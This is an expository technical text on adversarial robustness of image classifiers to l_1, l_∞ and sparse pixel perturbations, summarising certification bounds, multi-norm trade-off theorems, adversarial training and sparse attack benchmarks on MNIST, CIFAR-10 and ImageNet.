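Suppose we have guarantees for an l_1 ball of radius ε_1 and an l_∞ ball of radius ε_∞, neither of which contains the other. Croce and Hein asked what l_2 radius these guarantee together. The norm inequalities alone give the larger of ε_∞ and ε_1/√d. The exact answer for an arbitrary classifier is hardly better. The shortest change outside both balls moves one coordinate by ε_∞ and spreads the rest of the l_1 budget evenly over the others, which gives an l_2 radius of

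√( ε_∞² + (ε_1 − ε_∞)²/(d − 1) ).

A linear classifier does much better. Its boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on the correct side of it, their convex hull does too. Let s > 0 be the amount by which the score at x favours the correct label. Since neither ball contains a change that flips the answer, the worst-case linear changes give

ε_1 max|w_i| ≤ s and ε_∞ Σ|w_i| ≤ s.

The sum of the w_i² is at most max|w_i| times Σ|w_i|, so ‖w‖_2 is at most s/√(ε_1 ε_∞). The l_2 distance to the boundary, s/‖w‖_2, is therefore at least

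√(ε_1 ε_∞).

This is the exact radius of the largest l_2 ball inside the hull when ε_1/ε_∞ is a whole number. Otherwise, the exact radius is slightly larger. For other values of p above 1, the corresponding radius is ε_1^(1/p) ε_∞^(1 − 1/p). Neither formula contains d. The table compares the l_2 radii for the values that Croce and Hein used in their experiments.

| Basis of the l_2 guarantee | MNIST, ε_1 = 1, ε_∞ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε_1 = 2, ε_∞ = 2/255 |
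|---|---|---|
| Norm inequalities | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| Union of the balls | 0.105 | 0.037 |
| Convex hull | 0.316 | 0.125 |

At the most favourable ratio of the two radii, the hull's l_2 radius is about 3.8 times the union's for d = 784 and 5.3 times for d = 3,072.

### Why the network must be linear around the input

For a ReLU network and a correctly classified input x, Croce and Hein measure the l_1 and l_∞ distances from x to every hyperplane that bounds the linear region containing x, and to every hyperplane where another label's score would equal the correct label's. If ρ_1 and ρ_∞ are the smallest l_1 and l_∞ distances, the balls around x with these radii lie on the same side of every hyperplane as x, and so does their convex hull. The network is therefore linear and correct on the hull, which guarantees an l_2 radius of at least √(ρ_1 ρ_∞).

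The argument fails if the original guarantees extend beyond the region, because the network can then change slope between the two balls and make an error inside the hull. In the CIFAR-10 example, a classifier could be correct throughout both balls but err when one coordinate moves by just over 2/255 and all the others by about 0.00065. That change has an l_2 norm of only 0.037.

Croce and Hein trained networks with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries and the boundaries of the network's linear regions away from the training inputs in both l_1 and l_∞. They used existing verifiers to check robustness to the union of the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ balls. On MNIST, with an l_2 radius of 0.3, the verifiers proved that the robust error was at most 20.8 percent, while attacks found errors on 12.4 percent of the images. On CIFAR-10, with an l_2 radius of 0.1, the bound was 64.6 percent and attacks found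 errors on 63.8 percent of the images, but the network misclassified 47 percent of the images even when they were unaltered.

Under attack on MNIST, a network adversarially trained on all three norms made errors on only 4.9 percent of images, fewer than the penalized network. It may well be more robust, but this is unproven, because the verifiers could not certify any image against the union.

These guarantees cover few sparse changes. Even a change to a single colour pixel can have an l_1 size of 3, which exceeds the l_1 radius of 2.

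### Data that force a choice between norms

On some data, no classifier can be robust to both l_1 and l_∞ changes, even though a classifier can be robust to either one alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple model with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong coordinate and n weak ones.

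- The strong coordinate x_0 equals y with probability p_0, which is at least ½, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak coordinate is independently normal with mean yη and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √n.

The theorem concerns an l_∞ adversary with radius 2η and an l_1 adversary with radius 2. For every classifier, the average of its robust errors against the two adversaries is at least ½. Its robust error against an adversary that can choose either kind of perturbation for each input is therefore also at least ½.

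To prove this, let the l_∞ adversary shift every weak coordinate by −2yη. This gives the weak coordinates the distribution they have under the opposite label and leaves x_0 unchanged. Let the l_1 adversary replace x_0 with −x_0, a change of l_1 norm exactly 2, and leave the weak coordinates unchanged. A + input after the l_∞ attack then has the same distribution as a − input after the l_1 attack, with x_0 matching label + and the weak coordinates matching label −. Any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other, so the classifier's accuracies against these two attacks add up to 1.

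Suppose there are 10,000 weak coordinates with η = 0.02, and p_0 = 0.95. A rule that uses only x_0 has 5 percent error, with or without the l_∞ attack. A rule that adds up the weak coordinates has 2.3 percent error without an attack and 2.4 percent under the l_1 attack. But if the adversary can choose either attack, no rule does better than guessing.

The l_1 attack in the proof changes only one coordinate, so the theorem also holds if we replace the l_1 ball with a sparse set of budget 1. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data model is much simpler than real data and that the theorem does not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

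An adversary can also mix l_1 and l_∞ perturbations, using a fraction β of the l_1 radius and 1 − β of the l_∞ radius. The perturbations available to this adversary form the convex hull of the two balls, so a linear classifier has the same robust error against the mixture as against the union of the balls.

For nonlinear classifiers the two errors can differ greatly. Suppose we reduce the l_1 radius in the example above to 1.95 and raise the l_∞ radius to 0.042. A classifier can output the sign of x_0 when x_0 is within 0.042 of 1 or −1, and the sign of the weak sum otherwise. The l_∞ adversary cannot push x_0 out of this range. The l_1 adversary can move x_0 from 1 only as far as −0.95, which is not within 0.042 of −1, so the classifier uses the weak sum. Its robust error against the union is at most about 7.3 percent. But a mixing adversary can set x_0 to 0 with 51.3 percent of the l_1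 radius, which leaves 48.7 percent of the l_∞ radius, enough to shift the weak means to 0. No information about the label remains, so every classifier has an error of at least ½.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's network classified 61.1 percent of images correctly when the attack could choose either an l_1 or an l_∞ perturbation, and 58.0 percent when it could mix the two. They take this small difference as a sign that the network is close to linear near the data.

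### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real images show a similar conflict by adversarially training networks against one norm or several. For the last row of the table, they trained on whichever of the three attacks raised the loss most on each image. The figures are the percentages of 1,000 MNIST test images classified correctly.

| Trained against | Unaltered | l_∞, radius 0.3 | l_1, radius 10 | l_2, radius 2 | Any of the three |
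|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| l_1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| l_2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If robustness to one attack did not conflict with robustness to the others, a single network could match the best result in every column, and its accuracy against all three attacks could reach 71.8 percent. The trained network's accuracy is 19 points lower.

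On CIFAR-10, with an l_∞ radius of 4/255 and an l_1 radius of 7.8, the shortfall was only 5 points (61.1 percent compared with a possible 66.2). Robustness carried over better from l_1 to l_∞ than from l_∞ to l_1. The l_1-trained network kept 53.4 percent accuracy under l_∞ attacks, while the l_∞-trained network kept 16.4 percent under l_1 attacks. Containment explains almost none of the l_1-trained network's result, because the largest l_∞ ball inside an l_1 ball of radius 7.8 has a radius of 0.65/255, well below the attack radius of 4/255.

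These accuracies are only upper bounds, and they can be loose. The l_∞-trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 78.1 percent under a gradient-based l_2 attack, but 14.0 percent under one that used only the network's predictions. Tramèr and Boneh found that the network's first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, so small changes to them have no effect, and the gradient does not indicate that larger changes would. The networks trained on all three norms also learned to filter out low pixel values.

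Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed the attack used in training. At each step, their method computes the best move for each norm, brings the resulting perturbation back into that norm's ball if necessary, and keeps the perturbation that raises the loss most. A single attack can therefore switch between norms. At the MNIST radii above, the trained network reached 58.4 percent accuracy against the union, compared with at most 42.1 percent for earlier methods in their tests. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 in l_∞, 0.5 in l_2 and 12 in l_1, it reached 47.0 percent, compared with 40.6.

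This training only narrows the gap. The improvement on MNIST may be smaller than it looks, because Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4 percent at the same radii with their own attacks. Later work such as *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) extends l_∞ training to unions.

Shirian and colleagues retested Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with l_1 attacks of size up to 4. Combining their attack success rates with the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives a robust accuracy of at most 71 percent. The same calculation gives at most 80 percent for a network trained only against l_1 changes. About five points of that difference were already present on unaltered images. The two networks were also trained with different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the loss in accuracy from covering more norms.

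### Changing a few pixels

Sparse changes are harder to search for than l_p changes because the sparse set is not convex. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) presents an attack, Sparse-PGD, that separates the choice of pixels from the choice of their new values. It gives every pixel a continuous score, changes the k pixels with the highest scores, and uses gradients to update both scores and values. If the attack gets stuck, it starts again with random scores.

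Zhong and colleagues combined two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search attack, into a standard test called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. They also used Sparse-PGD for adversarial training.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) adds another attack, which uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels but makes a change only if it brings the image closer to misclassification. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that remained correctly classified when an attack could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any valid colour. The last column counts only images that withstood both sparse-AutoAttack and the new attack.

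| Training | Sparse-AutoAttack | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Against l_∞ changes (five networks) | 5.2 to 8.9 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| Against l_2 changes (four networks) | 4.7 to 13.7 | 3.9 to 11.1 |
| Against sparse changes | 35.2 | 31.9 |
| Against sparse changes, TRADES variant | 61.3 | 56.3 |

Robustness to l_∞ or l_2 changes carries over only slightly to sparse changes. An ordinary network did even worse than networks trained against l_∞ or l_2 changes, with 0.1 percent accuracy after changes to just 10 pixels. It isn't clear whether l_2 training helps more than l_∞ training. In two pairs of networks with the same design and from the same researchers, the l_2-trained network was ahead in one, with 6.2 percent accuracy compared with 2.6 percent, and the l_∞-trained network was ahead by 0.3 percentage points in the other.

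The networks trained against sparse changes are far more robust, although how much more depends heavily on the attack. On the TRADES network, the better version of Sparse-PGD left 80.5 percent of images correctly classified, Sparse-RS left 61.4 percent, and the new attack left 58.0 percent. Together, the attacks left 56.3 percent. The network had been trained against Sparse-PGD with a budget of 120 pixels, so its resistance to that attack is weak evidence that it resists others. All the figures in the table are upper bounds, which a stronger attack could lower.

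On ImageNet, l_∞ training gave ResNet-50 networks no clear benefit against changes to 20 of the 50,176 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 was correct on 15.0 percent of images after all the attacks, and two l_∞-trained ResNet-50s were correct on 16.9 and 14.8 percent. An l_∞-trained network with a different design, XCiT, reached 42.9 percent. Without an ordinary XCiT for comparison, we can't tell whether the training or the design accounts for the higher accuracy.

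A network that is robust to sparse changes is not necessarily robust to l_p changes. Maini and colleagues describe two versions of a digit classifier by Schott and co-authors, both robust to sparse changes. One was also robust to l_2 changes but not l_∞ changes, while the other was robust to l_∞ changes but not l_2 changes.

### Whether l_1 attacks rely on large changes

Training against l_1 changes may not protect a network against sparse ones, even though Zhong and colleagues call the l_1 ball the closest convex alternative to the sparse set. An l_1 ball must have a radius of 60 to cover every change to 20 colour pixels, five times the radius that Maini and colleagues used. L_1 attacks also don't have to be sparse. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Jiang and co-authors, who found non-sparse l_1 changes that fooled networks and that an earlier l_1 attack had missed.

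Shirian and colleagues measured how concentrated successful l_1 changes are. The effective number of altered coordinates is (‖δ‖_1/‖δ‖_2)², which equals n when n coordinates change by the same amount. They ran the APGD-l_1 attack with and without a cap on the change to each coordinate, keeping the total l_1 change the same. The table gives medians for successful attacks on ordinary networks.

| Images and cap | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective number, uncapped | Effective number, capped |
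|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 37 | 90 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.46 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |

The attack kept at least 95 percent of its success under both caps, but only because the caps applied during the search. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished CIFAR-10 perturbations to 16/255, the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when it searched under that cap. The large changes are therefore essential only to the perturbations that the uncapped attack finds.

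Large changes to individual coordinates matter more when attacking l_∞-trained networks. If the cap on each coordinate is no larger than the l_∞ training radius, every capped l_1 change lies inside the l_∞ ball the network was trained to resist. On two l_∞-trained XCiT networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-l_1 lost more than 5 percent of its success under every cap tested, even 64/255.

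A second attack, SLIDE, gave a different result on the ImageNet network: its success rate did not fall under a cap of 4/255. However, it succeeded on only 6.0 percent of the correctly classified images, while APGD-l_1 succeeded on 20.8 percent with the same l_1 budget. SLIDE may have succeeded only on images where small changes were enough.
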